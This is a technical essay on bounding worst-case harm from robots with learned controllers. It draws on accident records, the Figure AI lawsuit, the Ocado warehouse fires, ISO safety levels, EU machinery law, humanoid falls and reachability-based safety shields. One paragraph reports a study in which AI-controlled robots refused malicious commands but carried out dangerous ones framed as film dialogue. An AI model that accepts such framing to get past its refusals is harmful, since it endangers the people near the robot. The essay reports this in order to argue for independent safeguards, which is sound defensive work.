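RecallCheck reproduces an OSHA report from June 2017 in which a robotic gantry at an Ohio factory struck a man in the back and bent him over a machine. A fixed handle pierced his upper chest, and he went to hospital. An assessor should therefore list the points and edges that a robot could push someone onto, as well as those on its tool.

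With a learned controller, that list has to cover everything within the arm's reach. Watching the robot first is also less useful, because a learned controller may move differently if the light changes or a part lies at a new angle. With a programmed arm, two uneventful cycles are fairly good evidence of where it will go on the third.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

There is much less evidence about humanoid robots, and some of it is disputed. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a US company that builds general-purpose humanoids, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted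 to get a robot to market quickly.

His most specific allegation is that impact tests on the Figure 02 robot produced forces twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult's skull. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* also reports the skull-fracture claim. Figure has said it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a ruling or settlement.

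Both sides have a lot at stake. *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Gruendel is suing over his dismissal and that investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before he filed the case.

Gruendel's allegation is physically plausible, even for a robot without extraordinary strength. Most of the Magdeburg volunteers felt pain at 130 N on the forehead, and twenty times that is 2,600 N. The two-mass model gives about the same force, 2,680 N, when the 12 kg arm hits a clamped head at 2 m/s.

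But his two ratios are consistent only if the force that fractures a skull is less than ten times the force that causes pain. With a pain threshold of 130 N, the fracture threshold would be below 1,300 N. An assessor would need to know which thresholds he used, how fast the robot was moving, which part of it hit the target, and whether the target could recoil. Until the test data are public, the figures are a reason to measure humanoids independently, but they can't support a bound.

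### Two fires at Ocado's warehouses

Ocado, a British online grocer, uses robots that drive along the top of large storage grids and pick out groceries. Its Andover warehouse had two grids, each about 120 m long, 80 m wide and 6 m high, which were not designed for people to enter. In February 2019, a fire that started with one robot destroyed the building.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the fire, partly from Ocado's camera footage. At 01:41 an electrical arc started a fire while a robot was charging. The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* adds that a fault in the charging unit had set the robot's plastic lid alight. The smoke detection system missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it at 02:15. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew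 significantly. Staff called the fire service about an hour after ignition.

By then the fire was deep inside a grid that firefighters couldn't enter. They fought it for four days but lost the building. The number of robots in the warehouse is uncertain. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's July report gives it as over 500, while its *Presentation* (2019), from September, gives it as over 1,000.

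In its *Final Results*, Ocado Group wrote off £111.8 million for the warehouse and associated assets. By the end of its 2021 financial year, the company had recorded £206.3 million in insurance income from the fire, and the claim was still open. That income includes payment for rebuilding costs and lost business, so it overlaps with the write-off and can't be added to it.

The robot itself had very little energy compared with the goods around it. It was charging, so it was presumably standing still and had no kinetic energy. IFSEC Global gives the robots' top speed as 4 m/s, at which a 100 kg machine would have 800 J of kinetic energy. A battery storing one kilowatt-hour would hold 3.6 million joules, less than a third of the energy in the half-litre bottle of ether. If each cubic metre of the grids held 20 kg of goods and packaging, and these released 15 million joules per kilogram when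 burned, they held about 35 trillion joules in total, roughly ten million times as much as the battery.

The robot's mass, the battery's capacity and the amount of fuel are assumptions, but the gap would still be enormous even if they were far off. As in the laboratory example, limiting the robot's speed or force would have made no difference.

Ocado had another fire on 16 July 2021 at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London, this time after three robots collided on the grid. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), the sprinklers worked, nobody was injured, and the fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid. The company estimated about £10 million in write-offs and other direct costs, less than a tenth of the Andover write-off, and another £10 million in operating losses. CIR Magazine's *Ocado counts the cost of warehouse fire*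 reports that Ocado lost around 300,000 orders, worth about £35 million in revenue.

Ocado attributes the smaller loss to its fire protection, including measures it introduced after a safety review in 2019. The Andover timeline makes that believable, but two fires with different causes can't show how much each measure contributed. The Hampshire authority also had a policy interest, since it used its July report to ask members to reaffirm their support for sprinklers.

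Independent investigators of the Erith fire called the collision highly unusual, the only one with such an outcome in billions of moves by that model of robot. Ocado modified the robots afterwards. A large fleet makes billions of moves within a few years, so this record offers limited reassurance for a worst-case analysis. The Andover fire shows that a loss close to the maximum foreseeable loss can happen in a building with detectors, sprinklers and a fire service nearby. The detectors missed the fire, the sprinklers were off for part of the time, and the fire service was called late.

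### What the records leave out

These counts can't give a reliable accident rate because the records don't include how many hours people spent near robots. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of the period he studied and 22 in the second. Over roughly the same years, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The number of robots is a poor measure of exposure, so these figures can't establish that robots became safer, though they might have. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* also reports the growth in robot numbers but not the hours of contact.

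Suppose someone spends ten hours a year inside the fence of a running robot, and someone else spends 2,000 hours a year working beside an unfenced one. If both types killed the same number of people per robot each year, the fenced type would be 200 times as dangerous per hour of exposure.

The counts are also uncertain. The census Layne used has no separate code for robots, and he thinks his keyword search probably missed some deaths, for example where the description used "manipulator" instead of "robot". Maintenance appears in 42 percent of his cases before 2005 and 73 percent afterwards, but the later descriptions were also more detailed, so the increase may not be real.

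Keyword searches can produce false matches. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 cases under "Robot" between January 2019 and February 2024. One is a death from natural causes, and in another a worker lost a finger while removing a tyre from a rim.

Compensation claims capture some of the less serious injuries that death and severe-injury records mostly leave out. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* found that about a fifth of claims came from overexertion and similar strain, which no collision model would predict. About three quarters involved robotic arms in a shared workspace, which the study calls collaborative applications. That share is surprisingly high for a period beginning in 2001, so the category may include any job done close to an arm. The claims cost more than $8.3 million in total.

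Different reporting rules also make countries hard to compare. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, or about 34 a year. The US severe-injury study found about ten a year. The Korean figure may be higher only because it includes milder injuries. Near misses, which would be useful for finding new scenarios, usually leave no public record.

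For assessing learned control, the largest gap in these records is the apparent lack of data on robots that use it. Most of the deaths in Layne's study appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, and his data end in 2017. The severe-injury study ends in 2022, before companies began selling robots controlled by vision-language-action models. While there are few such robots, we would expect no recorded deaths from them, whether or not they are safe.

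A future accident can be worse than any on record, just as it can be worse than any case found by searching through simulations. The Andover fire was the first in the UK in a building of that kind, so an assessor relying on British records a month earlier would have found no such losses.

Four people had entered a robot cell in Alabama when the robot restarted, and one of them died. The accident record shows one death, but a worst-case analysis would have to consider whether the robot could have killed all four.

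## Evidence that safety limits will hold when a part fails

The operator in Alabama died because a robot that had stopped started moving again. A presence sensor can prevent that, but only if it is working while someone is inside the cell. Speed and force limits also protect people only while they are working. If a limiter holds the 12 kg arm from the earlier calculations to 0.25 m/s, the peak force on a clamped hand is 237 N. If the limiter fails and the learned controller commands 2 m/s, the force rises to 1,897 N. Anyone who gives 237 N as the worst case therefore needs evidence that the limiter will keep working, which usually comes from certification.

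### Two channels that check each other

A simple speed limiter has a sensor that measures how fast the joints turn, a computer that compares the reading with the limit, and a switch that cuts power to the motors. If the sensor sticks at zero, the limiter never acts, however fast the arm moves. Engineers therefore often duplicate all three parts to make two channels. Either channel can stop the arm on its own, and the arm also stops if their readings disagree. ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related control systems, requires that no single fault disable the safety function in a category 3 design.

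The comparison matters because an unnoticed fault leaves the arm with only one working channel. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour), and self-checks find any fault within T hours. Both channels then fail within the same interval at a rate of about λ²T. This rate is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour with a check every eight hours, but about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly a thousand times higher, with one inspection a year.

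That formula assumes the channels fail independently. An overheated cabinet, a bad batch of sensors or a mistake in shared software can disable both at once. If just 2 percent of failures disable both channels, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ double failures per hour, which is 250 times the rate of independent double failures under the eight-hour check. More frequent checks would then help very little, and using different parts in the two channels would be better.

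### Performance levels

A performance level tells the assessor how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not act if someone needed it.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
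| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

With the eight-hour check, the two-channel limiter above fails about 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which puts it in level d. The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to switch, so the engineer has to add up the failure rates of all the parts. Three parts that each fail 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour would meet level d separately, but together they would fail 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour and meet only level c.

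One failure in a million hours is one in 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of 500 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulates two million hours annually, so its owner should expect between 0.2 and 2 dangerous failures a year for every level d function. Most would probably injure nobody, because a failed limiter does no harm until the robot exceeds the limit. A programmed arm might not exceed it for months, but an arbitrary controller could do so in the next second, so the assessor can't count on finding the fault first.

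The failure rates also leave out human mistakes. If an installer types 2.5 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s, the limiter will enforce the wrong limit even if every part works.

Until 2025, ISO 10218 required level d and category 3 for all safety functions. IBF Solutions explains that the new second part instead lists a default level for each function, which a designer can depart from after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The default is d for the reduced-speed limit and for the protective stop, which is triggered by a device such as a light curtain. It is only c for the emergency stop, presumably because a person has to notice the danger and press the button, so no design should depend on it alone. According to Nelson Shea, the first part now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011.

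The revision may also allow a single channel. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview based on the draft, lists a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as an alternative to category 3. Two channels are still preferable for a worst-case analysis, because an engineer can test whether the arm survives a single fault by pulling out a wire, while the failure rate is an estimate that depends on assumptions about how long components last.

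### Class I and Class II robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 also sorts robots into two classes. Jacek Taczała, who manages industrial robot products at Mitsubishi Electric, gives these thresholds:

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the manipulator | Up to 10 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Maximum force | Up to 50 N | Over 50 N |
| Maximum speed | Up to 250 mm/s | Over 250 mm/s |
| Usual requirement for safety functions | Level b | Higher, typically level d |

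A robot must meet all three limits to count as Class I. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to be in Class II. KEBA says Class II robots must have a safety function that monitors their speed when an engineer guides them with hand controls in reduced-speed mode.

The Class I thresholds fit the collision model well. If no part of a 10 kg arm moves faster than 0.25 m/s, its kinetic energy is at most 0.31 J in any posture. If it hits a clamped hand while its motors push with the full 50 N, the peak force is about 272 N, just under the 280 N limit, and the sustained force is far below the 140 N limit. But 0.31 J is nearly three times Thumm and colleagues' limit for the face and about sixteen times their limit for an edge against a clamped hand. A small arm with a knife therefore needs better safeguards than its class suggests.

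The lower requirement is acceptable because the arm is weak and slow. That reasoning is circular if only a level b software limiter keeps the arm slow, because the arm could move fast if the limiter failed. Taczała says the thresholds apply to design parameters, and ANSI notes that the standard specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. An assessor should check what the motors can do with the software limits switched off.

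### How far away a person has to be

Speed and separation monitoring avoids contact with a moving robot by stopping it before a person arrives. ISO/TS 15066 gives the distance at which the robot must begin to react:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for the part of the body, such as an outstretched arm, that can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

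Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake steadily to a halt. C is 0.2 m, and the two sensing errors add up to 0.1 m. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m, and the robot covers 0.1 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. With C and the sensing errors included, the total is 1.19 m.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the same braking force.

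| Case | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.19 m |
| Robot at 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m |
| Robot at 2 m/s | 2.22 m |
| Reaction takes 0.5 s | 2.23 m |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 1.75 m |
| Robot speeds up from 1 to 2 m/s before it brakes | 2.17 m |

A monitor that uses the robot's current speed to calculate the required distance from a person is reliable only if the robot doesn't speed up during the reaction time, but a learned controller may accelerate until the brakes take over. The calculation should therefore use the highest speed that an independent limit allows, unless something also limits acceleration. Slow image processing can increase the required distance as much as doubling the robot's speed does. The formula ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time a person reaches it, so someone can still walk into it.

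### Keeping the limiter separate from the model

If a robot relies only on a model trained to avoid people, a single error could both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the stop. For example, if the model misclassifies a hand on the table as a napkin, the arm may reach for the hand without slowing down. A separate limiter with its own sensors doesn't share that error. It is also small enough for engineers to examine fully, and it needs no changes when a developer retrains the model.

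In *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), Barez calls for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. He and his colleagues found that AI-controlled robots refused openly malicious commands but carried out dangerous ones presented as film dialogue. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), Michael Bearman argues for separate safety systems in warehouses.

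Reichwein (2026) goes further in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, arguing that "the layer that refuses must not interpret." He wants fixed limits and responses that engineers can list completely before the robot runs. His company sells services in this area, but the argument is sound for speed, torque and joint position, which a robot can measure without recognising anything.

A limiter this simple makes the robot less useful. At 1 m/s the arm has to stay 1.2 m from people, so it can't hand anyone a bowl. It can come closer if it moves slowly enough for safe contact, but then clearing the table takes much longer. Force limits also rule out some jobs. Holding up a 23 kg box takes about 225 N, but ISO allows only 140 N for sustained pressing on a hand. A robot that lifts such boxes needs either a limiter that can distinguish a box from a trapped hand or a rule that keeps people away while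 it lifts.

Fixed limits also miss dangers that depend on context. In Barez's example, a robot pouring from a kettle can make the same movement whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. His proposed zones and brake would help only if the zones covered everywhere the water could land.

### When the limiter has to recognise people

A laser scanner can stop a robot for any object that enters an area, without identifying the object. In a busy warehouse, the robot would stop for every passing pallet. Manufacturers would like the limiter to react only to people, and the practical way to do that is with a trained model.

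Performance levels don't suit such a model well. Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour and its detector misses one approach in 100,000. That gives 10⁻⁴ missed approaches per hour, a hundred times the highest failure rate allowed in level d. To meet that limit, the detector could miss at most one approach in ten million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about 30 million independent approaches without a miss.

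A second channel protects less against errors in an AI model than against hardware faults. Two cameras can protect against a dirty lens, but if both feed the same model and it fails to recognise someone crouching behind a box, both channels miss the person. A laser scanner is a better second channel because it fails for different reasons.

In *Built for the Real World*, the company Agility Robotics says developers who use AI in safety functions should measure how well the models perform and determine why they fail. They should also keep monitoring robots in use for new conditions and for drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance. The company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on this use of AI. Monitoring can reveal a weakness after a near miss, but it does not protect the first person the detector overlooks.

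The assessor should therefore calculate the harm with and without working detection. Suppose the arm in the worked example slows to 0.25 m/s when it detects someone and otherwise moves at 2 m/s. If the detector misses a hand and the arm clamps it, the worst-case force is 1,897 N. A conventional limiter that holds the arm below 1 m/s whether or not the detector works would reduce that to 949 N, which is still far too much for a hand.

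### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* notes that this date has not changed, although the EU has delayed parts of its AI Act. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but six high-risk categories need an outside assessor, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). These categories include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the outside assessment covers only the learned safety system.

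Under this rule, a learned person detector in a limiter could therefore need outside assessment, but a learned motion controller constrained by a conventional limiter would not. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep learned components separate from the limiter.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a detector that a developer trains once and then freezes. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) thinks it does, because the detector's behaviour comes from learning, whenever that learning took place. This reading is not a ruling, but a manufacturer who relies on a narrower one may need an assessor at short notice if the narrower one is rejected.

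The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed high-risk AI in machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's technical requirements. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation) that must apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover subjects such as risk management, training data, accuracy, human oversight and serious-incident reporting. They are unlikely to set a maximum harm, so the manufacturer will still have to work one out.

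This leaves up to 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without its detailed AI requirements. The French organisation EUROGIP points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the general health and safety requirements apply fully during this period. Manufacturers may also use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show conformity, once the EU has listed suitable ones. The 2025 editions of ISO 10218 get their legal status from the old directive, so manufacturers should also check their status under the new regulation.

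The Omnibus also defines "safety component" to include both AI meant to protect people and AI whose failure would endanger them. A vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm near a person could meet this definition even though nobody intended the model as a safeguard. The manufacturer's best counterargument would be that a limiter keeps the harm small whatever the model does. Meeting the definition is only one of the conditions for high-risk status.

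### What survives a model update

Reichwein argues that developers can move a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to another robot, but that the safety evidence from the first robot doesn't apply to the second. His example is Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind introduced on 30 July 2026. One version of the model controls a humanoid with either of two kinds of hand, and a fixed robot with two arms. Each combination of robot and hand has its own masses, forces and places where a person's hand could get trapped, so each needs its own calculation.

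The reverse case, a new model on the same body, is easier because a worst-case bound already allows for any command. How much the assessor has to repeat depends on what changes:

| Change | What the assessor has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained motion model, same tasks | Nothing in the bound, if the limiter is independent |
| Retrained motion model, new tasks | The list of objects, people and scenarios |
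| Retrained person detector | The detector's tests, and possibly the outside assessment |
| New gripper, or the same model on another robot | Forces, clamping points and stopping distances |

New tasks are the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose an update teaches the kitchen robot to open drawers. Its motors and speed limit haven't changed, but it can now reach the bread knife. The bound still holds if the analysis allowed for the drawer being opened, but not if it counted a closed, unlocked drawer as a barrier.

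Updates can also change who is legally responsible. Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need further protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that fine-tunes a robot's model should find out beforehand whether the change would count as a substantial modification.

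### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power works for a robot arm on a pedestal because its brakes hold it in place. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so an emergency stop can make it fall.

A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 m releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 480 J. The limit for chest tissue in the collision model is about 1.6 J. Only part of the 480 J would reach a person, because the floor and the robot's structure absorb much of it, and a glancing blow transfers less than a direct one. But even 1 percent, or 4.8 J, is three times the chest limit, and someone lying on the floor under the robot could absorb far more.

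Engineers at Agility Robotics once added an external safety controller to the company's humanoid robot, Digit, but the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. They then put a separate safety controller inside Digit to intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that Digit's safety functions meet level d. The engineers also added a category 1 stop, which is unrelated to the category 3 design described above. The Robot Report explains that this stop keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power.

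Even so, Agility kept its robots behind physical barriers at customers' sites. Melonee Wise, then an executive at the company, said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". Cooperative safety means that robots and people share a space without barriers but stay a safe distance apart. It is less demanding than collaborative safety, where a robot and a person may handle the same object at once.

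Agility designed Digit 5, unveiled on 15 September 2026, for cooperative safety. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when someone comes round a corner. If a 70 kg robot first lowers its centre of mass by 0.4 m under control, a fall would then release about 206 J instead of 480 J.

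But kneeling works only if the robot detects the person in time and its legs, sensors and balance software keep working until it is kneeling. Reichwein's simple limiter can cut the power but can't make a robot kneel. On a legged robot, the balance software is therefore part of the safety function and needs the same kind of evidence as the limiter.

The detector in Digit 5 is also a learned model. NVIDIA says Agility is building its human detection on NVIDIA's safety hardware and software. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT Robotics will supply a handheld stop control and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. An outside sensor could detect someone the robot has missed, but the robot would still need to stop without falling.

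Agility's account of its safety work describes the design but doesn't give the rate at which the robot falls or fails to detect people. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, which is encouraging for general reliability. But earlier models ran behind barriers, and Digit 5 is not due to ship until 2027, so those hours are poor evidence about working near people. Even 65,000 hours next to people without a dangerous failure would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of such failures is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is nearly fifty times the upper end of level d.

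No international standard yet covers robots that have to balance. ISO 10218 assumes that the machine is stable without balancing, and Reichwein reports that ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance, was still a working draft on 30 July 2026. Agility is helping to write it and has both relevant experience and an interest in the result. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

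China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. At that speed a 70 kg robot has about 9 J of kinetic energy, less than 2 percent of the energy it can release by falling. The separation formula does not account for falls either. A robot 1.75 m tall can stop correctly 1.2 m from a person and still fall on them, so the distance has to allow for the robot's height, its outstretched arms and whatever it is carrying.

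## Proofs that contact stays below a harm limit

A hardware speed limiter can work without fault and still let a robot arm cut someone if the limit is too high for the arm's tool. A mathematical proof can rule this out by showing that no command from the learned controller leads to a contact above the harm limit, as long as the stated assumptions hold.

Engineers can try to prove that the learned network itself has a safety property, for example that it never commands a joint to turn faster than a given speed. Or they can prove a property of a safety shield, which checks the network's commands before they reach the motors. Today's robot models are far too large for the first approach, but researchers have run shields on real arms.

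### Pushing bounds through a network

A network verifier starts with a range of inputs and a property that the output should have. It then tries to prove that every input in the range gives such an output, or to find one that doesn't. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use a very small example to show one of the difficulties. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons combine them:

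y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The next layer adds the results, so z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose z is the speed of a joint and the limit is 3. Substituting gives z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, so the network always keeps the joint's speed within the limit.

Interval bound propagation, the verification method that needs the least computation, passes on only the range of each neuron. Here y₁ and y₂ each range from −2 to 2, so the method gives a range of −4 to 4 for z. But y₁ and y₂ can't both be 2, because x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once, and the separate ranges don't include that information. The bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 3, so the verifier returns "unknown".

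The error grows with the number of layers. If a network repeats the first layer of the example, each repetition doubles the calculated range, while the true range doubles only every two layers. After 20 layers the calculated range is 1,024 times too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw a similar effect in networks that recognise handwritten digits. When they used interval bounds for some of the inner layers, the final bounds shifted by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

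Better methods express each bound in terms of the original inputs, which gives the exact range in the example. But many networks contain neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative, and to reach a definite answer, a verifier may have to treat "on" and "off" as separate cases for each one. Fifty such neurons can give 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a thousand trillion. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verification can also run out of memory. One run needed about 1.5 GB for a digit-recognition network whose weights take up 1.5 MB.

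*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks that the leading tools competed on. The table compares some of them with a robot model of 3 billion parameters, a plausible size for a vision-language-action model.

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, with five inputs | 13,000 |
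| Networks in the vision-transformer benchmark | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Largest image classifier in the competition | 138 million |
| Robot model | 3 billion |

The robot model is about 22 times the size of the largest network in the competition. It is about 40,000 times the size of the vision transformers, which are a more relevant comparison because vision-language-action models are also built from transformers. The networks in that benchmark are deliberately shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

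The narrow scope of each proof may be a bigger obstacle than network size. *Veriphi* (2026) reports verifying a network of 105.8 million parameters that plans aircraft logistics for Airbus. The tool took 2.6 seconds per problem and succeeded on 4 of 10 sampled problems, but each success covers only changes of up to 5 percent around one problem. The vision-transformer benchmark is similarly narrow, since it tests whether tiny changes to the pixels of one picture can change the label.

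A proof would have to cover every scene the robot might meet, and nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a hand. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) likewise argues that a proof covering all of a language model's inputs is feasible only if those inputs have a compact formal description. Without one, a verifier that treats the model as a black box has to try every input, and a 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁶⁰ twenty-word instructions. Even a successful proof would no longer apply once the developer retrained the model.

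Network verification is more useful for small networks with few inputs, such as the one for aircraft collision avoidance. An engineer might use it to check a small learned component inside a limiter. The verifier can also contain mistakes, so the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

### One cycle of the SARA shield

The proof for a shield covers the arm's movement, not how the network chose it, so it holds for a network of any size. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield that stops the arm before a person can reach it. The later SARA shield (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis), by Thumm and colleagues, allows contact if the arm's energy is low enough. Each cycle of the SARA shield took about 6 milliseconds on the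 researchers' hardware.

Suppose the learned controller sends the arm towards a bowl while someone dries dishes next to it. In each cycle the shield does the following:

1. It plans a path towards the commanded position, takes only the next 6 milliseconds of it, and adds a braking path that brings the arm to a stop along the same route.
2. It calculates all the space that each part of the arm could occupy during the step and the braking, including an allowance for control errors.
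3. It calculates all the space that each part of the person's body could occupy in the same time.
4. If the two spaces overlap, contact is possible. The shield then works out whether the contact could clamp the person, and compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part.
5. If every possible contact passes, the arm carries out the 6-millisecond step. If any contact fails, the arm follows the last braking path that passed.

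The calculated spaces come from reachable sets, which contain every position and speed the robot or the person could have within the given time. Suppose the tracking system can be wrong by up to 2 cm and is 20 milliseconds late, and the step and braking together take 306 milliseconds. A hand moving at no more than 1.6 m/s then stays within 0.02 + 1.6 × 0.326 ≈ 0.54 m of its measured position. Software usually can't calculate the exact sets, so the shield encloses them in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. The capsules are slightly too large, which can cause an unnecessary stop but not a missed contact.

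The shield decides whether a contact could be constrained by checking for something solid on the other side of the body part, such as a table or another part of the arm. It rules out clamping if the body part can't reach that surface in time, if the gap is too wide to trap even a large person's limb, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface. If two hands could be on top of each other, the shield adds their thicknesses and uses the lower of their energy limits.

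The limits for a hand depend on the shape of the tool:

| Tool shape | Hand clamped | Hand free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J |

In one test posture, the researchers calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kg for their arm. With that mass, a tool with an edge could approach a clamped hand at up to 0.10 m/s and a free hand at up to 0.42 m/s.

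The arm can still move much faster than this with someone nearby, because the limits apply only when contact is possible. An arm travelling at 1 m/s passes the check if its braking path would slow it enough before the person could touch it.

### Why each safe step leads to another

The proof works by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. At the beginning of every later cycle, the shield has a braking path it has already verified. If the new plan passes, the arm takes one step and the new braking path replaces the old one. If the new plan fails, the arm follows the old braking path. Either way, the arm begins the next cycle with a verified way to stop, so the same argument applies to every later cycle.

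This argument holds whatever movements the learned controller proposes. At worst, the controller proposes one unsafe movement after another, which keeps the arm at a standstill. A slow calculation need not be dangerous either, because engineers can treat a late result as a failed check. The calculation took 0.41 milliseconds on average.

The energy check compares the energy with the limit only at the start and end of each short interval, so it can miss a higher peak in between. Over a few milliseconds the difference should be slight, but a strict bound would need a margin for it.

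Braking whenever a command is unsafe also interrupts the robot's task. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) calculate the reachable set for all available commands at once and choose the safe command closest to the one the controller gave, which should interrupt the task less often. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) restrict the controller to movements within a safe region around the arm's current posture. They report less than half the performance loss of a state-of-the-art alternative, but their guarantee against collisions is probabilistic, so it can't supply a worst-case bound on its own.

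### What the SARA experiments measured

Thumm and colleagues tested their shield on a Schunk LWA 4P, a light robot arm. They first recorded six people doing five tasks next to the stationary arm: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving in screws and assembling a robot module. This gave 30 recordings of three minutes each. They then simulated how far the arm would have travelled along a pick-and-place path under different safety methods. The table gives the results for a blunt tool, as a share of the distance covered with no safety method.

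| Method | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit speed according to reflected mass | 83.4% |
| SARA | 92.6% |

The reflected-mass method comes closest to SARA, but it assumes the person stands still, so it has no proof for people who move. On the real arm with an edged tool, SARA covered 93.7 percent of the distance, compared with 55.9 percent for the method that stops at the last moment.

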